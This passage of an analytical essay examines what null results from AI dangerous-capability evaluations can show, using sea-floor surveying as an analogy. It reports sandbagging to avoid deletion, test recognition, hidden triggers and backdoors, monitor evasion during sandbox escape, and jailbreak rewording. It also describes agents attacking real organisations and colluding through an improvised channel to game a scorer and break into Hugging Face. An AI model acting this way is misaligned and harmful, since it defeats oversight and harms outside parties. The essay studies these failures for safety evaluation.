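Every bound in this section applies only to the mixture of tasks and conditions that the evaluators sampled. To show how badly a bound can fail elsewhere, Kaur imagines a group of requests that make up nearly all of what users ask but almost never appear in the tests. The model could be harmful on every one of these requests and harmless on everything else, and the tests could still show no harm. Applying a bound to real use therefore requires a separate argument that the tests resemble real use. That argument is especially difficult to make for malicious use, because attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working. Jones and colleagues left that problem to later research.

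A low success rate also does not show that a model is incapable of a task. A finding that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed applies to the conditions tested, whereas a claim that the model cannot do the task covers every prompt, tool and form of further training that anyone might try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on capabilities in this wider sense.

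Kaur agrees that getting no harmful output from a set of prompts, however large, is almost no evidence about whether a model could produce it under some other procedure. This is true of a test that would rarely bring out the capability even if the model had it, but not of every null result. If skilled testers would succeed with 90% of the models that could do the task with the best available help, their failure cuts the odds that a model has the capability to a tenth of what they were, as would a null result from any other test with the same detection probability.

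A model can have a very low measured success rate on a task and still be able to do it. Suppose a model fails all of 100,000 independent attempts to break into a type of server using text alone, but would succeed every time if an attacker gave it a program for examining the server's software. The evaluators could correctly report a success rate below 3 in 100,000, but that rate would apply only to attempts made without the program.

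## When a test reaches the capability and still misses it

If evaluators never give a model the program it needs to break into a server, they haven't tested the condition that matters, and they can fix this by adding the program. A test misses in a different way when evaluators supply the program and a capable model still fails. Heck's lead line missed the coral off Puerto Rico in this second way, swinging beside it without touching it.

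A null result looks the same whether the test never covered the right condition or covered it and missed the capability, but the remedies differ. When a test covers the right condition but has a low detection probability, covering more conditions will not help. Evaluators have to improve the test itself, or at least measure how often it misses.

### Ordinary ways to miss a capability

A model can fail because the instructions were poor. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. Some of these misreadings may reflect a real weakness, since a user's instructions would often be no clearer. Evaluators can check whether the instructions caused a failure by rewriting them and running the task again.

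Evaluators find it harder to supply missing tools when the tools are dangerous. AISI used to give models open internet access in its cyber tests, as an attacker would, and turned off some of the models' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents being tested in July 2026 took action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tests are safer now, but a model that needs something from the internet to finish an attack may fail on AISI's network and succeed for an attacker.

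The number of attempts matters whenever success depends partly on chance. Angell and colleagues got harmful answers to far more requests when they repeated each one 10,000 times, though the repetition overcame refusals more than a lack of skill.

On long tasks, too little computing time has a similar effect. According to the headline on Constantin's article, GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy in five hours. If AISI had stopped every run after one hour, it would probably have recorded 12 failures by a model that can break into that network every time.

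A score can badly understate a model's capability if evaluators count refusals as inability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's tests of how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving AI agent. In one experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

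If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have cut the 45% to about 16%, and readers might have thought the model hardly better than its predecessors. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because a model that declines the hardest cases is then scored on the easier ones.

Faulty set-up or scoring can make a null result worthless. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat instead, and wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A scorer who checked only whether the model had solved the task would have recorded a zero for a run that showed considerable skill.

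Developers can go beyond these repairs by training a model further on the dangerous task and testing the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Its researchers trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and the copy still did worse than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for both. A null result after that much effort is far stronger evidence than one from ordinary prompting, because the researchers had already tried much of what a malicious user might do. But it depends on the training methods and data OpenAI had in 2025, and anyone can try again with better ones.

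### Measuring how often a test misses

Evaluators can estimate a test's detection probability if they have a positive control, a model known to have the capability. They mix it in with other models, have testers run the test without knowing which is which, and report how often the test detects the capability in the control. The testers need to be blind because people who know a model can do something will keep trying until it does.

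A stronger model can serve as a control. Researchers can also create a control by password-locking a model, which means training it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular string. They can then prove that the model has the ability by including that string in the prompt.

AISI used the same idea to check an automatic monitor that looks for cheating. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed, and still described its counts as lower bounds. This caution is sensible, since cheating that people can find is probably also easier for a monitor to find.

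GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved the Zero Energy range, so it now has positive controls. Their successes show that a model can solve the range with the tools AISI provides, so a broken network is no longer a likely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. They don't show how often the test would detect a model that is only just capable of such an attack. Similarly, surveyors may be certain to cross a large shoal but still likely to miss a boulder.

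A few controls give only a rough estimate of a test's detection probability. If the test detects all *n* controls, the lowest detection probability compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the *d* for which *d*ⁿ = 0.05. This lower bound is about 22% for two controls, 74% for ten and 95% for 59. These figures assume that the controls are independent, which is doubtful if the same people made them all by the same method.

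### Models that fail on purpose

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, even though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

Psychologists can catch people who exaggerate an impairment by giving them multiple-choice questions and looking for scores that are worse than guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing gets 25 right on average and has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A person who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this sign in small language models told to underperform, but the models tended to favour particular positions in the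 list of options instead of avoiding the right answer, so their scores would look much like honest guessing.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test of detection, with positive controls and blind testers. One team of researchers trained five models. Two underperformed on some tasks unless they received a password, and the password had to raise each model's score on at least one task by at least 10 percentage points. The other three had no hidden ability, though the team could give them odd but harmless habits.

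A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers by reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one underperformer, missing the other and wrongly flagging all three honest models. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time they identified the underperformer they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

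Elicitation worked much better than detection in the game. Training on a single correct example of the task restored every underperforming model to full performance. Prompting, training on other tasks, and training the models not to refuse did not do this reliably. The single example also raised the scores of some honest models, so it was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging.

That weakness matters less for a claim that a dangerous capability is absent, because evaluators need the model's best score and do not have to decide whether the earlier, lower score was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove any sandbagging.

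This training requires a correct example, which evaluators may not have if no human can do the task or if writing out the answer would itself be dangerous. Evaluators also need permission to train the model. A capability may be easier to restore in a model that researchers have password-locked than in one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Taylor and colleagues made only ten models across a practice game and the final game, too few to estimate how often such methods would work.

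### Models that recognise tests

A model that underperforms only in tests must be able to recognise them. AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of the runs of one test, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, and that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

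The 96% is hard to interpret without a matching figure for real work. If the model also wondered whether it was being tested in 90% of ordinary jobs, its suspicions would do little to distinguish tests from real work. Models can also mistake real use for a test. Mythos 5 attacked real people in AISI's July 2026 incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

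If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, evaluators cannot assume it hasn't noticed. IAPS cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%).

A model may recognise a test without changing what it does. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs of such a change during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. The objection is fair, because readers need the size of the effect to correct the results for it.

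Those audits mostly concern propensity. A model that recognises a hacking exercise as a capability test has no obvious reason to do worse at it, and might try harder. To sandbag, it would also need a reason to fail and enough skill to fail convincingly. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger, and recognition of tests more common, than it believed.

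### What it costs that a model can react

Surveyors who find no rock can search again with a different instrument, and each empty search reduces the remaining doubt because rocks don't move to avoid the vessel. Evaluators lose some of this benefit if a capable model might hold back in every test they run.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that each test would detect it 90% of the time if the model tried its best. The table uses Bayes' rule to show the chance that the model has the capability after a run of null results. The last two columns allow for a 5% or 20% chance that a model with the capability would hide it every time. All these percentages are illustrative.

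| Null results | Model never hides the capability | 5% chance that it always does | 20% chance that it always does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 2.1% | 7.9% |

With a model that cannot react, evaluators can make the doubt as small as they like by testing more. With one that can, the doubt stops falling at a level set by *p*, the chance of the capability before testing, and *h*, the chance that a capable model would hide it:

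*ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*)

After two tests, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from *h*, so eight more tests would add almost nothing. Evaluators would do better to reduce *h*, for instance by training the model on a worked example before testing it.

This problem is milder for surveyors. If their sonar cannot detect a certain kind of object, they can switch to a wire drag, and the object will not respond to the change. But a model that is good at recognising tests may also recognise the new one.

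### A condition rare in testing and common in use

Hiding from tests is one example of behaviour that depends on a condition evaluators seldom meet. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculated how wrong evaluators could be, in the worst case, about a model that behaves this way if they used black-box testing, giving it inputs and looking at its outputs without examining how it works inside.

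Imagine one model that is safe and another that behaves identically except when its input contains some trigger, which always makes it do harm. The trigger appears in a fraction *t* of test inputs and a larger fraction *u* of inputs in real use. If evaluators run *n* independent tests, the chance that they never meet the trigger is (1 − *t*)ⁿ. When that happens, they have seen nothing that could distinguish the two models, so they have to give both the same estimate of risk. But the true risks are zero and *u*, and no single estimate can be close to both. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the models, the average error must be at least:

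*u*(1 − *t*)ⁿ / 4

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in half of all real requests. Evaluators who run 520 tests have a 95% chance of never meeting it, and the formula gives a cautious minimum of 12 percentage points for their average error. If they saw only clean results and estimated 25%, midway between the two possible rates, they would be 25 points out whichever model they had.

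More testing helps eventually. If the trigger appears in one test input in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering it, by the rule of three, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

Srivastava shows that choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help even skilled testers if the trigger inputs follow no pattern, because *n* tests still have at most an *nt* chance of including one. But such a trigger is, on average, just as rare in real use as in testing, so the risk it creates is small. To get a trigger that skilled testers can't find but that is common in use, Srivastava needs cryptography. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use holds a secret key for making triggers, and testers without the key have no feasible way to make one. This is a good description of a deliberately planted backdoor, but a much less natural one of an accident of training.

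*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues more generally that if a model can infer that it is being evaluated, its behaviour during the evaluation cannot rule out different behaviour elsewhere. Neither argument shows that real models do behave differently outside tests. Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical ones have hidden triggers. The bounds also assume that the unsafe model shows no sign of being unsafe without its trigger, whereas a real one might behave slightly oddly, which testers could investigate.

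The premise is more realistic for some triggers than for others. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contains little snow and whose owner lives somewhere snowy. The formula applies if evaluators draw their tests at random from that data, but they know that snow exists, so they can test the car in it. The trigger "nobody is testing me" is much harder to deal with because evaluators cannot add it to a test. They can only try to make the test hard to distinguish from real use.

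The Mythos 5.2 result gives a rough idea of how close current models are to the limit. In 4% of runs, the model did not consider whether it was being evaluated. If it underperformed only when it did consider this, 74 runs would give evaluators a 95% chance of seeing it perform normally at least once, and Srivastava's limit would hardly matter. But the 4% may be too high, because the Opus 4.6 figures suggest that a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

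### What access to the internals could change

Srivastava also analyses evaluators who can use a probe, a small program that reads a property from a model's internal activity. If the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger is present, about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from testing are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

This result depends mostly on the samples from real use. By the same inequality that Srivastava uses, evaluators who could tell harmful answers from harmless ones would need only about 740 of them to reach the same precision without a probe. A probe is more useful when the answers alone don't reveal the problem, as with sandbagging, where a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one.

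The evidence for probes is mixed so far. In the auditing game, they correctly flagged deception in one underperforming model across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms about honest models, and the team found it hard to know when to trust the probes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that internal organisation differs consistently between honest and sandbagging conditions across different kinds of model, and explores using these differences to recover the hidden ability.

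Researchers can also use a technique called steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it works, for instance to weaken its recognition that it is being tested. If the model's score stays the same, recognizing the test was probably not lowering it. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, points to the use of steering in alignment evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and argues that outside evaluators also need the access that steering requires.

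Outside evaluators often lack full access to a model. For its September 2026 observations on Mythos 5.2, METR relied on API access, which lets evaluators send a model inputs and read its outputs, and on some information from Anthropic. Evaluators with this access can improve their prompts, add tools and run more attempts, but they can train the model on a worked example or examine its internals only if the developer lets them.

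## Where a model's behaviour differs from a seabed

Even with full access to a model, evaluators can test only some of the tasks and conditions that matter, and have to infer how the model would do in the rest. Hydrographers make a similar inference about the water between their soundings. They rely on five premises about the sea, which are true or nearly true in most places:

- The area has known bounds.
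- Distance has a clear meaning, and the depth at one point is evidence about the depth nearby.
- Hazards have a minimum size worth finding.
- The bottom changes slowly.
- Ships do not look for the rocks.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, whereas a rock stays the same whether or not it is being surveyed. Even for a model that always performs as well as it can, the logic of charting applies only as far as these premises do.

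### Known bounds

Surveyors could report in 2019 that they had covered 14% of Canada's Arctic waters because the total area can be measured. Evaluators can list conditions that might affect a model's behaviour, such as the tools, the language of the request and the number of attempts, but they have no total to measure their coverage against because nobody can show that the list is complete.

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into a company's systems under a condition that seems not to have been on the list. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, using several models, and meant each to work alone.

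METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task asked for help through Artifactory, a shared store that agents could install software from. It wrote its message in folder names, which other agents could read. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

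The agents were mainly trying to find out how the ExploitGym scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR found that the group achieved things no agent could have achieved alone, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments.

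OpenAI does not seem to have tested what such a large group could do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company meant to keep agents isolated in most training and evaluation, and allowed delegation between them in only some samples. In those samples, according to OpenAI's technical report, a model could launch a small number of helpers, which communicated through an official tool. The models were outside these conditions when they used the message board, because agents with unrelated tasks were working together through a channel they had improvised.

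But people at OpenAI had already seen agents do this. On 12 May an agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and by late May an internal team had noticed message-board activity. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network traffic to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory in this way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. The reviewers' note about the 39-foot sounding off Cuttyhunk Island was also a recorded sign of danger that nobody followed up in time.

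AISI's own incident that month also began with a routine exercise, which compared an existing cyber range with a new one using seven models and 122 runs.

The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that OpenAI's list of conditions was incomplete, but weaker evidence about any one model. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, although GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, a simulated network, but neither those failures nor the break-in shows whether a group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents would have solved it.

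The message board also undermined the way evaluators count evidence, because the statistics for clean tests assume that runs are independent, which fails when agents share answers.

Adding a condition to the list of those to be tested can make earlier testing look much less thorough. Suppose evaluators have tested 60% of the combinations they listed, always with a single agent. If they add group size as a condition, with three settings (one agent, a few, or hundreds), their coverage falls to 20%, although their results are all still correct. Surveyors would face this problem only if the sea turned out to be three times as large as they had thought.

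Evaluators can draw their own boundary, as surveyors do when they chart one harbour, and claim only that a single agent, with certain tools and no internet access, did not succeed. This wording is sensible, but the result is useful only if the model stays inside the boundary when people use it. The ExploitGym agents were not supposed to have internet access, and got it by exploiting flaws in Artifactory that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Limiting the claim therefore doesn't let evaluators set bounds on everything a model might do.

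### What neighbouring results show

A charted depth of 41 feet is good evidence about the depth a few metres away because most seabeds are fairly smooth at that scale. We also have an agreed way to measure distance across a seabed, but no obvious way to measure the distance between two tasks for an AI model. Breaking into a web server is close to breaking into a mail server if we compare the purposes, and close to repairing a web server if we compare the knowledge required.

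*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes a way to measure this distance. Its method rates each task on scales for the knowledge and mental skills the task demands, such as knowledge of natural sciences. A rating of 0 means almost no demand. Two tasks with similar ratings on every scale are neighbours, even if they come from different tests and concern different subjects.

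Researchers then give a model the rated tasks and work out how often it succeeds at each level of one scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

Here *d* is the level of demand, *a* is the model's ability and *k* sets how steep the curve is. When *d* equals *a*, the model succeeds half the time, which is how the method defines ability. If *a* is 4 and *k* is 2, the model has an 88% chance of success on a task at level 3 and a 12% chance at level 5. The method assumes that the task's other demands are lower, so this one determines whether the model succeeds.

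The rated collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 items from 20 existing tests, with each item rated on 18 scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which extends the approach from capabilities to propensities, explains that researchers can also use the ratings to predict a model's performance on individual items. If these predictions are accurate, a failure on one task is evidence about untried tasks, much as a sounding is evidence about the depth nearby.

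Two features of ADeLe limit its use for assessing dangerous capabilities. Its items are all text, whereas an attack on a network takes many steps with real tools. Its scales also put everything harder than their highest reference point into a single top class, "5+". The most worrying tasks are likely to be very hard, so many could fall into this class, where the ratings distinguish least between tasks.

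Other evidence also suggests that abilities rise together. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy. If so, a model's results on ordinary programming tasks should help evaluators predict how well it can hack.

The results for individual skills are less consistent. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges of several kinds. The newer model's average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Predicting the evasion score from the other gains would have given the wrong answer. It would be more dangerous for evaluators to see no progress in one skill and assume that there was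 none in the others.

A model's score on one version of a test can also be a poor guide to its score on another. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data.

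How hard a task is for humans is not a reliable measure of distance either. AISI ranks cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, but calls this an inexact predictor because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete some that people find hard.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as changes of task. Kaur lists published attacks that get around a model's refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role play. A model may learn to refuse a particular wording without learning to refuse the underlying request. Kaur therefore recommends that evaluators report how consistently a model responds to different versions of the same request. Angell and colleagues likewise found that innocent rewording can change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude.

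A model's behaviour also depends on its setting. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This result and the refusal results concern propensity, so they do not show that a model's skill varies as sharply. But a model can fail a test of skill because it refuses, so these results still affect what evaluators can infer from a neighbouring null result.

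Kaur also measured how closely test prompts resemble what people actually ask. She compared AdvBench, HarmBench (another public set of harmful requests) and 9,089 real requests from a large public collection of chatbot conversations. The first comparison looked at the words the texts shared, and the second used a small neural network that represents their meaning. The table gives the average similarity.

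| Comparison | By shared words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Test prompts with real requests | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to users' real requests. By another measure, the two test sets were about as far from each other as from those requests. Kaur concludes that the two sets do not help evaluators work out what real use looks like.

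Most users ask for harmless things, so we would expect a set of harmful requests to differ from ordinary use, and the difference is less damaging than it sounds. Kaur acknowledges that the test sets could still be close to what attackers send. Nobody can check this, because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the test sets.

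Text similarity is also a poor measure of distance for evaluators. A model may respond in opposite ways to two requests that share nearly all their words, and requests with no words in common may require the same skill. ADeLe's ratings are closer to what evaluators need, because they describe what a task requires instead of how it is worded.

Soundings are good evidence of the depth between them on a sandy plain, but not among the boulders off Cuttyhunk. Hydrographers can usually tell from the geology which kind of bottom they are surveying. Evaluators know that a model's behaviour is uneven, but they are much worse at predicting where. They can reasonably use results from similar tests to estimate an average score or choose what to test next, but those results are weak evidence that there are no exceptions, which is mostly what a claim of absence means.

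### A minimum size worth finding

Surveyors know roughly how deep ships sit in the water, so they can ignore pebbles and choose equipment that will find the objects that matter. For an AI model, the "size" of a danger could mean how much harm a capability would enable or how often a harmful behaviour occurs.

Developers already use thresholds such as OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 to set a minimum for harm, so evaluators can leave out abilities that fall below it. Such a threshold is the closest match to a ship's draught, although one written in prose is harder to apply than a depth in feet.

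For frequency, Kaur's work supplies something like the cube sizes in the IHO's survey orders. If *n* independent tests are all clean, the smallest harm rate they can provide useful evidence against is about:

ln(*F*) / [*n*(1 − *r*)]

*F* is the factor by which the evaluators want the result to shift the odds, and *r* is the tolerable rate divided by the dangerous one. Suppose *F* is 100 and *r* is one half. With 520 tests, the smallest dangerous rate they can test for is about 1 in 56. With 100,000 tests, it is about 1 in 10,900. An evaluator could print this figure beside a clean result, just as a surveyor states the smallest object the sonar could detect.

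Unlike the width of a boulder, which is the same whoever measures it, the recorded rate of harmful answers depends on what the scorer counts as harmful. Kaur points out that a stricter scorer, who also flags borderline answers, will record a higher rate, which can bring a type of harm within the range that testing can deal with.

Deciding which rates of harmful answers are small enough to ignore is harder. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests and receives a million requests a day, it will give about ten a day. Ten rude answers might be tolerable, but ten sets of working instructions for a weapon might not be. Developers therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of harm, and need to revise it as more people use the model.

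Hydrographers also have to revise their minimum when ships with deeper draughts arrive, as the Queen Elizabeth 2 did in Vineyard Sound, so the need for revision does not by itself invalidate the comparison.

A more serious difference is that small capabilities can combine. On 10 July one of the ExploitGym agents found 14 sets of publicly exposed Hugging Face login details and posted them for the other agents. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to return its secret credentials. Agents then used another flaw to run commands on the servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to groups of machines. OpenAI warns that such attack paths "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

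Partial abilities can combine into a dangerous one, unlike two harmless boulders a kilometre apart on the seabed. A model that can do only one step of an attack becomes more dangerous if another agent, a person or a piece of software can do the rest. An evaluator who dismisses each partial ability as too small to matter may therefore miss a serious one that they form together. Testing whole attacks, as AISI does with its cyber ranges, is the best remedy, though it covers only the combinations that the range allows.

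### How long a null result lasts

Unlike a seabed, a model doesn't change once its weights, the numbers learned in training, are fixed. If evaluators run a saved copy with the same tools and settings in ten years, it should succeed about as often as it does today, so a null result remains valid for that setup. But people usually want to know what an attacker could do with the model next month, or whether AI models in general can do the task.

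Zero Energy shows how quickly the wider conclusion can fail. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it, came out in July. Constantin dates AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved it every time, to 10–13 November. Within about four months of GPT-5.6 Sol's release, its failures no longer indicated what OpenAI's best models could do.

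AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". Even specialists in these tests did not predict how long a null result on their hardest test would last.

OpenAI's own rating of its models changed just as fast. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, and in August it said it could not rule out "Critical" for the next model.

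Evaluators can make a rough estimate of how long a null result will last from the trend in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model can complete with a given reliability. If a task is *T* hours long, today's best model has a horizon of *H* hours and horizons double every *D* months, then models should reach the task in about:

*D* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months

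Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of *D* for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Later models have improved even faster. The table shows how much this revision shortens the time a null result stays valid.

| Length of the task compared with the model's horizon | If horizons double every 8 months | If they double every 4.7 months |
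|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 8 months | 4.7 months |
| 4 times as long | 16 months | 9.4 months |
| 16 times as long | 32 months | 18.8 months |

These averages describe a trend, but models are too uneven for them to be reliable for a single task. They are more useful for deciding when to test again than for promising that a capability will stay absent. Under the faster trend, a model's narrow failure at a task gives at most a few months' reassurance about its successors.

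A null result can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, different prompting or more tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). A better prompt or tool could appear the day after the test, and nobody would announce that the old result no longer held.

Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. After publishing its first results for Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a version from later in training, which did better and was the first to complete both of the ranges the institute had at the time. Evaluators should therefore report the exact version as well as the name, since readers may otherwise apply a result to different weights.

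Token budgets make a large difference because a longer run gives a model more chances to recover from mistakes. For The Last Ones, AISI plotted the number of steps each model completed against the number of tokens it had used, up to 100 million. Readers can see from the plot whether a model had stopped making progress or had run out of budget. However, there was less evidence at the larger budgets. AISI gave three of the older models 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only five each up to 100 million. None of the three finished The Last Ones. At the usual 95% standard, five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%.

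A fixed budget also buys more runs each year. The median solution of Zero Energy cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, an attacker with $5,000 could pay for 11 runs with the older model or 29 with the newer one. If each run had only a 5% chance of succeeding against a harder network, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with 11 runs and 77% with 29.

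A null result holds for a different length of time when it concerns models that anyone can download, because these models usually trail the leading ones. AISI found in 2025 that they were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks, and later measured a smaller gap. Once a leading model can do something dangerous, evaluators should probably expect a downloadable one to follow within months. AISI cautions that the earlier gap does not predict whether downloadable models will match the leading models' most recent jumps.

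Surveyors deal well with moving sandbanks by dating and repeating their surveys, although the ZOC grade does not show whether the bottom moves. Evaluators can repeat their work more easily. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, and AISI did its testing in four days. A null result remains valid for the same weights, tools and budget. When any of these changes, evaluators should treat the result as a reason for a lower starting estimate of the risk and test again.

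### Who is looking for the danger

A ship's crew tries to avoid rocks, and even on a random track the Queen Elizabeth 2 had only about a 9% chance of passing over the first rock it hit. Hydrographers can therefore accept more uncertainty where few ships go. A captain who wanted to hit that rock could keep trying, and 25 random passes would give about a 90% chance of crossing it.

Some people who use AI models are like that captain. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 26. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a rate that would be low for an accident offers little protection against someone who keeps trying.

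Attackers also learn from each other. Once one attacker finds a prompt that works, others can copy it, so the first success makes the next more likely until the developer repairs the fault. A ship running aground makes later groundings less likely, because surveyors chart the rock and other ships avoid it.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a search for weaknesses does not need a malicious person behind it, since the ExploitGym agents were trying to pass a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents which could reason for longer were more likely to join in. It now advises companies to assume that a group of agents may find any configuration mistake in their systems, even if everything else is correct.

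In most uses of AI models, such as getting help with a spreadsheet, nobody is looking for the one request in 100,000 that produces something dangerous. Evaluators can estimate the risk of accidental harm in ordinary use much as a hydrographer does, by multiplying how often a dangerous situation arises by how often the model fails in it.

Developers can also hinder people who are looking for the danger, which a harbour authority has no need to do. OpenAI makes its models refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky, and monitors more of what those users do. These measures help only while the model stays on the developer's own systems, because nobody can monitor what people do with a downloaded copy.

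Evaluators' best reply is to search as hard as attackers would. For a null result to count as evidence, the search has to succeed much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. Kaur describes a campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but also from 85% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of only 1.5. Even five independent failures raise them by a factor of only 7.6, less than the factor of 9 from one failure of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones.

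Evaluators also have less time than attackers. They usually stop when the developer has to decide whether to release the model, while attackers can continue for as long as it is available, using any tools that are developed in the meantime.

### How far each premise carries over

The verdicts below are for claims about dangerous capabilities. They would be more favourable for claims about accidents in ordinary use.

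| Premise | On a seabed | For an AI model | Verdict |
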